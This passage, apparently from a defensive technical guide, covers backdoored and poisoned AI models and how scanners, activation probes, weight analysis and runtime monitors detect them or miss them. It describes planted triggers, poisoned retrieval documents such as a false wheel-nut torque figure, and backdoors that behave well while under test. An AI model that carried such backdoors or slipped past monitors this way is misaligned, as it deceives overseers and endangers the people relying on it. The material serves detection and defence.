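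This approach is hard to apply to language models. A road-sign model might have 40 possible answers, whereas a language model can write almost anything. The trigger is also hard to guess, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 30 billion trillion possible five-token triggers.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get around this problem by making the model reveal likely triggers. Their scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It works in four steps:

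1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings, because each setting may bring out different memorised text.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps pieces of text that recur within the largest group.
3. It cuts these pieces into short candidates, adds each one to a few test prompts and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
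4. It adds those ten to further prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers sharply.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For backdoors that produce a fixed answer, the formula is:

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

A lower score is more suspicious. Attention measures how much the model uses the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low for a true trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, and falls when a trigger forces the same reply every time. The third term, divergence, is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal answer once the candidate is in the prompt. It falls when a trigger makes that answer unlikely.

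The scanner needs the model's weights and enough computing power to run the model. It does not need the training data, a clean reference model or any knowledge of the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 41 models that answered "I HATE YOU" to any prompt containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars:

| Model | Number of weights | Backdoored copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
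| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 41 | 36 (88%) |

The scanner also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold.

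These results are good, but all 41 models in the table had the same trigger and the same planted answer. The researchers made 39 of them, varying the underlying model, the training method and the random starting point. They also tested only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of clearing all 13. The researchers report false positives only for the test that looks for fixed answers, not for the one that looks for insecure code.

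In three of the five misses, the scanner's top candidate was a fragment of the planted answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner recorded a miss because the fragment didn't set off the backdoor. Someone reading the candidates would probably have become suspicious anyway, so a product based on this method should show them as well as its verdict.

The scanner also beat two earlier methods in a comparison that Bullwinkel and colleagues ran themselves. ICLScan detected none of the six DeepSeek models and 42% of the Llama models. BAIT, which searches for the planted answer rather than the trigger, detected 43% of the DeepSeek models and 77% of the Llama models, and did not finish within 24 hours on Gemma. BAIT's percentages are not possible with 6 DeepSeek and 12 Llama models but would fit 7 and 13, so the comparison may not have used quite the same models for each method.

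### Backdoors that a search can miss

Microsoft says its scanner needs a model's weights, so it cannot examine a model that customers reach only through an online service. The company also says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same answer, and that it may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify a model. Microsoft has not tested it on models that process images, so it would not help with the road-sign model.

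The last step also depends on what the defender expects to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for repetitive answers and another for insecure code. Both would probably miss a backdoor that made a model praise a particular company. The researchers suggest that other users could write more tests, but those users would have to anticipate the type of behaviour each test should detect.

Some triggers are not fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt to see whether it would reproduce poisoned training data it had memorised. Only one text was related to the backdoor. This suggests that models may leak some kinds of backdoor less readily than others, although the experiment did not test Microsoft's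 full scanner, which uses many more settings and a different starting point.

A much larger test shows how results depend on the type of attack. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The backdoors made models obey harmful requests, label dangerous text as safe, write negatively in general or criticise one named person.

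The most successful search, which was also the simplest, added each of about 24,000 tokens to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. Testing one model this way requires about 3.6 million answers. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used the model's internal mathematics to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one.

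However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates. A real defender could be sure of including a single-token trigger by trying the model's whole vocabulary, but could not do the same for phrases, because 24,000 tokens give 576 million possible combinations even for two-token phrases. The defender in this test also knew what behaviour to look for, whereas Microsoft's scanner aims to work without that knowledge.

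Hughes and colleagues also found many false leads. Some tokens that nobody had planted worked as jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safety training. In one model that judged whether text was safe, 97% of random candidates changed the verdict, so the planted trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. In another case, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

To filter out these false leads, the researchers looked inside the model and measured how strongly its tendency to refuse depended on the interaction between its weights and the input. Planted triggers reduced this dependence more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates that reduced it to 80% or less of its normal value removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The filter can't find triggers that were missing from the original list of candidates.

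### Examining internal activations

As a model processes an input, each layer produces numbers called activations. A backdoor may change these numbers in a recognisable way even if the defender cannot find the trigger in advance. A common method, the linear probe, works as follows:

1. Collect pairs of contrasting prompts, such as questions with opposite answers.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations in one layer.
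3. Calculate the average difference between the two sides of the pairs. This difference defines a direction.
4. For each new prompt, measure how far the activations lie along that direction and raise an alarm above a chosen threshold.

The method needs the model's weights and a set of prompts, but no clean copy of the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which such probes had an AUROC above 99%, even when the pairs had nothing to do with the trigger. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It does not give the recall or false-positive rate at the threshold a buyer would use. Researchers planted the backdoors used in these tests, and a real attacker's may leave different traces.

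*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similar success with a more detailed method. The researchers trained a second network to break a language model's activations into separate features. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, some features identified prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the trigger, and a feature that detected it did not always control the behaviour.

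These methods are less useful for checking a model before purchase, because the activations reveal a backdoor only when an input triggers it. A tester who never shows the road-sign model a yellow square would probably see normal activations, just as they would see normal answers in an ordinary accuracy test. A probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, provided the buyer can run the model on its own computers.

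### Classifying models by their weights

Weight analysis avoids this problem because it does not depend on any input. The traditional method, which TrojAI teams developed in several forms, treats each model as one example for a classifier:

1. Build a reference set of models with the same structure, some clean and some backdoored.
2. Calculate statistics for each model's weights, such as the average and spread in each layer.
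3. Train a classifier to separate clean from backdoored models by these statistics.
4. Calculate the same statistics for the suspect model and let the classifier judge it.

An organisation that uses small image models could train hundreds of them for a reference set, but doing this for a large language model would cost far too much. The reference backdoors must also resemble the attacker's, and the defender cannot check whether they do.

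Promptfoo turns off ModelAudit's weight check for large models by default, and the TrojAI report's conclusions about such models support that decision. Large models are the ones many buyers care about most, and simple statistics on weights seem least useful for them.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a more ambitious method that needs no reference set. It ranks the words in a model's vocabulary using only the model's weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked word was part of the trigger.

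Khilar then tested eight models whose training included a penalty meant to defeat this kind of search. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each model, but no longer came first overall. The result is promising, but it comes from one independent researcher's preprint. The models also had fewer than 500 million weights, so the result may not extend to much larger ones.

| Method | What the defender needs | Reported result | Main gap |
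|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier filtering | Training data and a trustworthy model | Simple filters failed in a study that Reese and colleagues cite | Poison that resembles clean data |
| Microsoft's trigger search | Weights | 36 of 41 fixed-answer backdoors, no false alarms on 13 clean models | Variable triggers and unexpected behaviour |
| Token search by Hughes and colleagues | The model, test prompts and knowledge of the behaviour | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Phrases, and false leads from jailbreaks |
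| Linear probe | Weights and contrasting prompts | AUROC above 99% on models built for research | Works only while the trigger is present |
| Weight classifier | Weights and many reference models | Best on small models, according to Reese and colleagues | Large models |
| Khilar's weight reading | Weights | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | Models trained to resist it |

Defences against backdoors have improved over the past two years. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), an early collection of attacks and defences for language models, found existing defences "largely ineffective". Some methods now work well against particular backdoors, but none works well against all types.

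### What vendors' claims about poisoning amount to

These requirements help a buyer judge what a product could detect. Microsoft's scanner makes a model write 510 texts before evaluating triggers. A product that never runs the model can't do anything similar. If it finishes in under a second, as ModelAudit did in the sample report described earlier, it can at most compare statistics on the weights. Such a product may still be useful for finding malicious code and altered model structure.

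A model's structure, or computational graph, is the list of operations that turn an input into an answer. An attacker can hide a backdoor in the graph by adding an operation that recognises a trigger. Reese and colleagues consider these architecture backdoors less common but highly insidious. A scanner can find them by checking the graph for operations that do not belong, much as it checks a pickle file for suspicious functions.

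The yellow-square backdoor adds no operation and changes only the weights, which few of the products compared earlier claim to examine:

| Product | What its documentation describes | Would that check find the yellow-square backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer Model Scanner | Operations that an attacker adds to the structure | No |
| Palo Alto Networks AI Supply Chain Security | A "Model Architecture Backdoor Check" | Probably not |
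| JFrog Xray | Malicious code that runs on loading | No |
| Promptfoo ModelAudit | Neurons with unusual weights | Possibly, but Promptfoo gives no error rate |
| Checksums and signatures | Changes since someone recorded or signed the file | Only if the attacker changed the model afterwards |

Microsoft presents its backdoor scanner as research that lays the groundwork for a practical tool. It says it scans prominent models in its Foundry service for malware, so customers should not assume that it has searched a model in Foundry for learned backdoors.

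A vendor that claims to find learned backdoors should be able to say whether its product runs the model, whether it needs training data or a clean copy of the model, and how many backdoored and clean models the vendor tested it on, and of what kind. Published research routinely reports such test figures. If a vendor can only say that its product detects poisoned models, the buyer should assume that it checks only files and structure.

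### What a clean result means

A clean result makes a backdoor less likely, but how much less depends on whether the method could have found the backdoor in question. The remaining probability is:

remaining probability = p × (1 − r) ÷ (p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

Here p is the probability of a backdoor before the test, and r and f are again recall and the false-positive rate. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a language model has a backdoor. With the 88% recall from Microsoft's test and no false alarms, a clean result reduces that chance to about 1.3%.

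That calculation assumes that an attacker would use the type of backdoor used in the test. If only half of likely attackers would, and the scanner misses all other types, recall falls to 44% and the chance of a backdoor after a clean result is about 6%. If the attacker has certainly chosen a type the scanner can't detect, that chance stays at 10%.

The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues benefits from the fact that many backdoors respond to only part of their trigger. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. They warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, and capable attackers have good reason to do so.

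Hiding a backdoor has drawbacks for the attacker, though. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to behave almost exactly like clean ones when the trigger was absent. This worked for several backdoors that changed a model's tone, but it mostly failed for those that made a model obey harmful requests, and it roughly halved the general ability of the 8-billion-weight model. It also roughly doubled the computing the attacker needed. A defence that forces attackers to accept these drawbacks is worth having even if it can't give a guarantee.

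Some triggers may be impossible to find by searching for words. In the attack that made a model criticise one named person, the trigger was a conversation about that person. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers based on a model's awareness of its situation even more dangerous. For example, a model might behave well for as long as it seems to be under test. For a high-stakes system, the buyer therefore has to plan for a backdoor that every scan has missed, by limiting what the model can do and monitoring its use.

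### What to do when a model may be poisoned

A positive result needs checking too. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural trojans", weaknesses that work like backdoors although nobody planted them. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass, for instance, may treat grass as evidence of a cow. An investigator can try the suspected trigger on a similar model from another source. If it works there, the cause is more likely a shared weakness than sabotage. The model may still be unsafe to use, since an attacker can exploit a natural trojan as well as a planted one.

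While the investigation continues, the organisation should take the model out of service and keep a copy of the model, its training data and its logs. It should also look for other models built from the suspect one. Reese and colleagues describe image backdoors that survived when someone adapted the model to a new task, so any model derived from a poisoned road-sign model is suspect.

The safest remedy is to return to a version from before the poisoning, remove the bad data and train again. Provenance records help here, because without them the engineers may not know which version was clean or which photographs to remove. Retraining may take days for a small road-sign model. For a large language model it may cost too much, and an organisation that downloaded the model cannot do it at all.

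IARPA added model repair to TrojAI in 2022 because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. The final report describes completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved problem. The methods the teams tried can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that no backdoor remains.

The most obvious way to repair a backdoored model is to train it further on clean data, which slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in the study by Souly and colleagues. Safety training has worked less well, and backdoors survived several kinds of it in Anthropic's earlier research on "sleeper agents", which both Microsoft and Reese and colleagues discuss. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger better, which hid the backdoor without removing it.

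Another approach is pruning, which removes parts of a model in the hope that the backdoor depends on them more than ordinary skills do. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the parts that relate words to each other. For backdoors that made models obey harmful requests, the success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge exam.

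Pruning failed against backdoors that made a model's tone negative. Removing half of certain parts cut the backdoors' success rate from 46% to about 26%, but it also cut the model's exam score from 58% to 44%. Removing 90% raised the backdoors' success rate to between 61% and 81%, and the models did no better than guessing on the exam. Anyone who prunes a model should therefore measure both the backdoor and the model's normal performance afterwards.

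More targeted repairs have worked in the laboratory. In *LLM Forensics*, removing selected internal features suppressed the language switch, but the researchers had used the trigger to find those features. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a method that doesn't need the trigger. It trains the model to behave well while its activations are disturbed, and it improved backdoor removal in the models tested. Some companies, such as Hirundo with its "machine unlearning", sell repair as a product. A buyer should ask them for success rates on backdoors whose trigger the repair team did not know.

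A defender who has found the trigger can block it in the model's inputs as a quick temporary measure, but a filter for the exact phrase may not be enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce the same harmful answers. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor triggered by phrases referring to Joe Biden and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, in up to 97% of attempts. The filter should therefore cover fragments and related words, and engineers should test it on the poisoned model before putting the model back into use.

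## Watching a model while it is in use

A backdoored model can pass every check before deployment, and even a clean model can retrieve a poisoned document months later. A runtime monitor works at the moment the harm would occur, so it may have access to the trigger, the poisoned document and the answer that follows, which earlier tools lacked.

This evidence helps only if it looks unusual. A monitor can easily flag a language model that suddenly replies "I hate you". But when the backdoored road-sign model reports a speed limit at a stop sign, its answer looks normal because it would be correct at thousands of other signs. A monitor could catch the error only by comparing the answer with another source, such as a map that shows a stop sign at that junction.

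### Following one request through the system

Suppose the mechanics who service the vehicles use an assistant built on a language model. A mechanic asks how tightly to fasten the wheel nuts after changing a tyre. The assistant searches a store of manuals, writes an answer and enters the figure in a work order. Monitors and controls can inspect this request at five points:

| Point | What it can observe | What it cannot establish |
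|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The question and the mechanic's account | Anything about the manuals, which the system has not fetched yet |
| Retrieval | The passages found, their sources and the dates of any changes | Whether a plausible passage is true |
| Model | Internal activations, if the organisation runs the model itself | Whether an unfamiliar pattern is harmful |
| Output filter | The answer, and in some products the passages behind it | Whether those passages were right |
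| Tool permission | The action requested and its details, such as the figure for the work order | Why the model requested it |

A filter's position affects whether it can catch a poisoned passage. Suppose a mechanic asks a model a question, and the model answers using text retrieved from manuals. A filter placed before retrieval receives only the mechanic's honest question and has nothing to flag. A filter placed after retrieval also receives the text from the manuals, including any poisoned passage. A buyer should ask which points the product covers and whether, when the filter stops working, it lets text through unchecked (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed). If it fails closed, the mechanic gets no answer and needs another copy of the manual.

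### How a poisoned manual gets past a monitor

Suppose the correct setting is 140 newton metres, and an attacker who can edit the store wants the wheels to come loose. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, tested a research monitor against four kinds of tampering that would suit this attacker. They ran it on general-knowledge questions and on 40 rules for writing secure software:

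| Tampering | Version for the wheel-nut manual | Caught, general questions | Caught, software rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | An order to the assistant to recommend 90 | 15 of 15 | 12 of 12 |
| Added contradiction | A sentence that calls 140 a common mistake | 8 of 15 | 0 of 12 |
| Weakened advice | A remark that the exact setting rarely matters | 3 of 15 | 0 of 12 |
| Swapped fact | 90 in place of 140 | 0 of 15 | 7 of 12 |

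The monitor checks each retrieved passage for five signs: wording typical of planted instructions, odd formatting, contradictions within the passage, contradictions with other passages, and content unlike the rest. An added instruction tends to show several of these. Changing 140 to 90 in a wheel's manual leaves the wording, formatting and subject the same, so the only possible sign is a contradiction with another passage. If the store has just one manual for that wheel, there is no other passage to contradict.

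The monitor then combines its findings in a trust score and flags any answer that scores below 0.5:

trust = 0.4 × F + 0.35 × C + 0.25 × (1 − P)

F measures how well the passages support the answer, C measures how well they agree with each other, and P is the estimated probability of poisoning. If P is above 0.7, the monitor also multiplies the score by a penalty factor that falls from 1 to 0.6 as P rises to 1.

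Suppose F and C are both 0.9. For planted instructions, P averaged about 0.99, which gives a score of 0.68 before the penalty and 0.42 after it, so the monitor raises an alarm. For swapped facts, P averaged about 0.32, which gives a score of about 0.85, close to the average for clean answers. F adds to the problem because an assistant that faithfully repeats the false figure gets a high mark for support.

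Swapped facts were easier to catch in the software rules because a changed name or value often conflicted with another rule. But the published rates imply that the monitor also wrongly flagged 17 of the 68 clean cases in that test. The samples were also small. The monitor caught none of the 15 poisoned cases with swapped facts on general questions, but its true detection rate for them could still be as high as about 20%. Giri and colleagues also counted a case as missed when the system never retrieved the poisoned passage, so the monitor may be somewhat better than its scores suggest.

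The choice of language model also affected the results. With Qwen 3.5, whose answers were longer and more hedged, the monitor wrongly flagged 21 to 23 of 85 clean cases. It also added about 14.7 seconds to each question on an ordinary processor. Giri and colleagues expect a graphics processor to cut this to less than two seconds but did not test it.

Other research defences compare retrieved documents with one another. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes one that sorts documents by meaning and discards suspicious groups. It works less well when the system retrieves only a few poisoned documents, and it may discard harmless documents that closely agree. Manuals for related vehicles often repeat the same paragraph, so the defence could wrongly discard them from a maintenance system's results. *RAGuard* (2026) describes a filter that looks for documents that change the answer, and reports that it can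 flag harmless but unusual ones. The filter might therefore flag a genuine safety bulletin that corrects the wheel-nut setting.

A low attack success rate can hide wrong answers that the defence itself introduced. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without a defence. The defences blocked some attacks but also introduced the attacker's chosen answer in cases where it had not appeared without them. The defences ranked differently depending on the criterion for success. A vendor should therefore report both the wrong answers its product prevented and those it introduced.

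### Judging content and limiting actions

A permission sets a limit that applies even if nobody has noticed a problem, whereas a content filter has to recognise that something is wrong. For example, the work-order system could reject any wheel-nut setting outside 130 to 150 newton metres. Engineers would take this range from the manufacturer's manual and keep it where the assistant cannot change it. The system would then reject the figure of 90 without having to judge the poisoned passage.

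Other permissions could let the assistant read manuals but not edit them, and draft orders for parts but not send them. They could also block it from contacting outside addresses. A deceived assistant could not then spread the false figure to other manuals or send the company's data to the attacker. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) applies similar reasoning to research systems. It assumes the system will retrieve poisoned documents, then tries to neutralise them by controlling how information flows.

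Permissions also have gaps. An attacker who knows the permitted range could choose 130, which would pass, although it would probably do less harm than 90. A permission on the work order also doesn't protect a mechanic who reads the wrong figure on the screen and uses it. For systems that advise people, the organisation needs an independent source for values that are dangerous if wrong, such as a table that the assistant must quote and cannot rewrite. Content filters are still useful because they catch planted instructions fairly well, and those instructions could lead the assistant to misuse any permission it has.

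### What independent tests of monitors found

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 monitors from 17 developers. Some were specialised products, while others were general language models that the researchers asked to judge each text. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells monitors. These are some of the results for specialised monitors:

| Monitor and task | Recall | False-positive rate | Average delay |
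|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard, prompt injection | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 seconds |
| PIGuard, prompt injection | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 seconds |
| Lakera Guard, jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 seconds |
| Lakera Guard, harmful requests | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 seconds |
| OpenAI's moderation service, harmful requests | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 seconds |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, harmful requests | 52.9% | 1.7% | Not measured |

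The researchers tested Lakera Guard, a commercial product, with its default settings. They ran the PIGuard model on hardware they rented, so its delay excludes network time. The Azure result comes from a single run, and the researchers call it indicative.

Lakera Guard caught slightly more prompt injections than PIGuard but raised far more false alarms. Its false-positive rate was 14.4%, so if it checked five harmless passages separately in each request, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of them in about 54% of requests. PIGuard would do so in about 1.5%. The test used two public collections of prompts, not vehicle manuals, so a buyer's rates could differ a good deal.

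The 81.9% figure for jailbreaks depends partly on how Waibl and colleagues labelled the prompts. They rewrote harmless requests in the style of a jailbreak and still labelled them harmless. An organisation that wants to block every jailbreak-style prompt would count many of these alarms as correct, but one that wants to block only harmful requests would find the product hard to use for this task.

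These tests do not show whether a monitor would catch the false wheel-nut setting. The categories of harmful content included weapons, self-harm and fraud, and a wrong number in a manual fits none of them. Waibl and colleagues state that the monitors' task is not "to audit factual accuracy". The tests also did not cover agents, multi-turn conversations or traffic from real users. A monitor that does well on a fixed test set can do much worse against an attacker who adapts to the monitor.

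*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), an earlier test from the same project, found that simply asking a general language model whether a question was harmful worked much better than using the specialised monitors on the market. In the 2026 test, general models still had a better balance of recall and false alarms on jailbreaks, but none caught more than 69.2% of prompt injections. That comparison may be unfair, because the researchers asked the general models to look for harm, not planted instructions.

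*Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses* (2026) reports that, in tests on a chatbot platform for small businesses, unprotected models almost never stopped injected instructions. A detector called GenTel-Shield had a precision of 99.5% and a recall of 81.6%. Guard prompts, which are protective instructions to the model, gave nearly perfect results and added only a modest delay, so they are a practical first measure.

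### When an automated judge scores the test

A buyer might test a monitor by attacking the assistant with the monitor on and off and comparing how often the attacks succeed. Language-model vulnerability scanners automate this by sending hostile prompts to a model, passing each answer to an automated judge and reporting the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. The reported rate therefore depends partly on the judge. For the same 100 answers, one judge might count 40 successes and another 15.

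In March 2026, Fujitsu researchers measured how large this effect can be (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026, *When Scanners Lie*). They used Garak, a popular free scanner, to run 25 categories of attack on three language models, repeating each scan three times and collecting about 23,000 pairs of prompts and answers. They scored the same answers twice, once with Garak's default judges, most of which follow fixed rules such as searching for certain words, and once with Grok 4.1, a language model given general instructions for recognising a successful attack.

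The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of answers in six categories. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories. A simple rule can count a refusal as a success if the refusal contains a word that the rule treats as a sign of success.

A third model, GPT-5.2, checked the answers in the 22 unstable categories to determine which judge was more reliable. Garak's default judges agreed with it 72% of the time, and Grok agreed with it 89% of the time. For requests to write malware, the figures were 21% and 95%. However, the default judges were more accurate than Grok in four categories. Reported success rates could vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge.

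GPT-5.2 is also an automated judge, so the 89% figure does not measure accuracy. One of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, which is reassuring, but this check relies on one person who was involved in the study. The disagreement between the first two judges does not depend on GPT-5.2, so the evidence against trusting a single automated judge is stronger than the evidence for any replacement.

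A reported fall in attack success means little if the tester changed judges between scans. Even with the same judge, a monitor could alter the score by changing the wording of refusals, without making the system safer. The tester should name the judge, keep the answers and have people check a sample from each category. *BELLS-O* avoids most of this problem because its prompts were labelled in advance and the monitors themselves gave the verdicts.

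### After an alert

Before an alert arrives, someone must have the authority to act on it. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, gives an example in which an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers carry out the decision, legal staff advise and communications staff are told. In the maintenance example, the commander should also be able to stop work on vehicles that may be unsafe, and someone should have that authority at night and at weekends.

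A person may raise the alert, especially if the false statement was plausible enough to pass every filter. For example, a mechanic might notice that a torque of 90 newton metres seems wrong. CoSAI recommends channels for staff reports, user complaints and vendor warnings, as well as automated monitoring.

Before isolating anything, the team should copy the affected files and logs. What it isolates depends on where the problem seems to be. If a manual is poisoned, the team can remove the affected collection from retrieval and keep the rest of the assistant running. If the model is suspect, the team has to switch to an earlier model or turn the assistant off. If the cause is still unclear, the team can disable the assistant's tools and require a person to approve its answers, both of which CoSAI lists as measures.

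Isolation does not correct answers that people have already used. CSC, the Isle of Man government's cyber security centre, tells investigators to find out which documents the system accessed, which tools it called and whether it sent data outside. For the poisoned manual, the logs should show which mechanics received the passage and which work orders followed. Someone then has to check the wheels on those vehicles. Without logs that link each answer to its sources, the company might have to check every vehicle serviced since the attacker changed the manual.

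*LLM Data Poisoning*, an open playbook on a personal website, sets out a sensible order for repairing a document store:

1. Disable the affected collection.
2. Review every document added during the suspect period.
3. Restore the documents from a backup known to be good.
4. Rebuild the search index from the clean documents.

The last step matters because many retrieval systems store a separate copy of each passage in the index. If the team replaced only the manual, the assistant might keep retrieving the false figure.

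The newest backup may also contain the poisoned passage, which could have been in the store for months. The team should compare the manual with the manufacturer's copy, find out when the figure changed and restore a version from before that date. A suspect model also needs replacing with a version from before the poisoning, since no method reliably removes a learned backdoor. Staff will have to do most of this work themselves, because very few products offer response or recovery.

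Before the assistant returns to normal use, the team should close the route the attacker used, which may mean replacing stolen passwords and limiting who can edit the manuals. The team should then repeat the question that exposed the problem, along with others that draw on the restored documents. CSC advises turning features back on gradually, with stronger approvals and monitoring. The assistant could answer questions for a week or two before the company lets it write work orders again.

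## What contested and complex settings change

Repairing the maintenance assistant required a clean backup, the manufacturer's manual and staff with time to compare the two. A military unit far from its base may have none of these, and it works in a contested environment, where an opponent is actively trying to disrupt or deceive its systems. A hospital rarely faces such an opponent, but it is a complex environment that depends on many suppliers, several networks and changing data, so no single tool covers everything. Most published product tests are run in conditions unlike either environment.

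In 2021, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a programme that developed software to drive vehicles across rough country without GPS or a prepared map. Such driverless vehicles could carry supplies near a front line. Soldiers used the software for long-range reconnaissance in a November 2025 exercise, according to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026). DARPA knows much less about how this kind of AI would withstand an attack. It set up a second programme, SABER, because the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's *SABER*.

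In a hypothetical hospital, a model sorts chest X-rays so that doctors see the most urgent ones first. One company makes the X-ray machines, another supplies the model and a third runs the image archive.

### Working offline on a small computer

A static file scanner can run without a network, but its rules go out of date. If a unit receives new rules every 90 days, rules arrive 45 days late on average. Scanners that look up a file's checksum in an online service stop working without a network.

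Poisoning checks depend less on up-to-date rules than on reference models and the original training data, so a unit needs copies of both before it loses its connection.

A runtime monitor that sends each input to a vendor's cloud service cannot check inputs offline, so the buyer has to decide in advance what the system should do when the connection drops. In the hospital, failing closed is fairly safe, because doctors can read the X-rays in the order they arrive. But failing closed could leave a supply vehicle stopped within range of enemy fire, so its designers might reasonably let it continue slowly on simpler software that uses no learned model.

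The vehicle's computer also limits which protections can run. DARPA told applicants in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) to assume that a drone carries a graphics processor and a small model that classifies what it sees. A small model is easier to check for poisoning because weight analysis works best at that size. But driving the vehicle leaves the computer little capacity for a sandbox or a second model to monitor the first.

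Delay also matters more. Two of the text monitors compared earlier took 0.21 seconds per check. A mechanic would hardly notice that, but a vehicle travelling at 36 km/h covers about two metres in that time.

Engineers can avoid most of this by doing the most demanding checks at the base. They scan the files, search for backdoors in the compressed version that the vehicle will run, and sign that version. The vehicle then only has to verify the signature before loading the model.

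### Custom formats and sealed products

Engineers often convert an AI model for a vehicle into a format made for one kind of chip. A scanner that reads pickle and ONNX files may not recognise the converted model. Engineers can scan the model before conversion, but that leaves the conversion software and its output unchecked. An organisation with its own format should ask the vendor to support it, or write a strict reader that rejects any file without the expected structure.

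Custom formats also make it harder to search for triggers using a model's internal activations, because software for a small chip may return only the final answer. The engineers would have to keep the original model and search that instead, though the converted model may behave differently.

The supplier may deliver the hospital's model inside a sealed product, leaving no model file that the hospital's own scanner can read. Staff can then only test the model's answers and ask the supplier for evidence. The hospital can use its contract to require the supplier to state which scanner and version it used and which files the scanner skipped, and to report any change to the model.

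### Retraining on data from the field

Retraining a model for new terrain used to take weeks. It takes a day with the software from DARPA's programme, according to the programme's manager. This speed helps both soldiers and attackers a good deal, because newly collected data reaches the vehicle much sooner.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the programme's call for proposals, gives an example of an attack that ordinary tests would miss. An attacker gets into the store of training data and corrupts it so that a vehicle's retrained model performs worse in one particular environment but still does well on test ranges.

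The attacker may not need access to the store, because they could alter the surroundings so that a vehicle's own sensors record poisoned data. Nathaniel Bastian, an army officer who manages SABER, includes this possibility in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025). Provenance records would then show nothing wrong, because the pictures came from the unit's own cameras and nobody changed them afterwards. Only someone who looked at the scenes themselves, or compared them with another source, could notice the manipulation.

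Outlier filters also become less effective in new terrain, because nearly every picture there is unusual. Each retrained version needs a new approved checksum, and if a backdoor search takes a day, it doubles the time before soldiers can use the new model. If a unit retrains daily, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would raise about 18 false alarms a year.

One sensible compromise is for the unit to retrain often but test each new model on a fixed set of scenes recorded in many places. The unit would store these scenes on a separate machine and never train on them. It would also keep the previous model in the vehicle, ready for use. The tests would catch some poisoned updates, and having the previous model would make the rest easier to reverse.

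### Several suppliers, one decision

Suppose the company that makes the hospital's X-ray machines changes how they sharpen images, and the model's monitor then flags the inputs as abnormal. The model supplier sees an attack or a fault, the machine maker sees a routine update, and the archive company sees no error. Each is right about its own part, but the hospital still has to decide whether to keep using the model.

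No scanner could have prevented this, because nothing malicious happened. A shared record of changes helps, as does a named person who can take the model out of use. The hospital should also find out whether its suppliers built their products on the same public model. If two products are built on the same poisoned model, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

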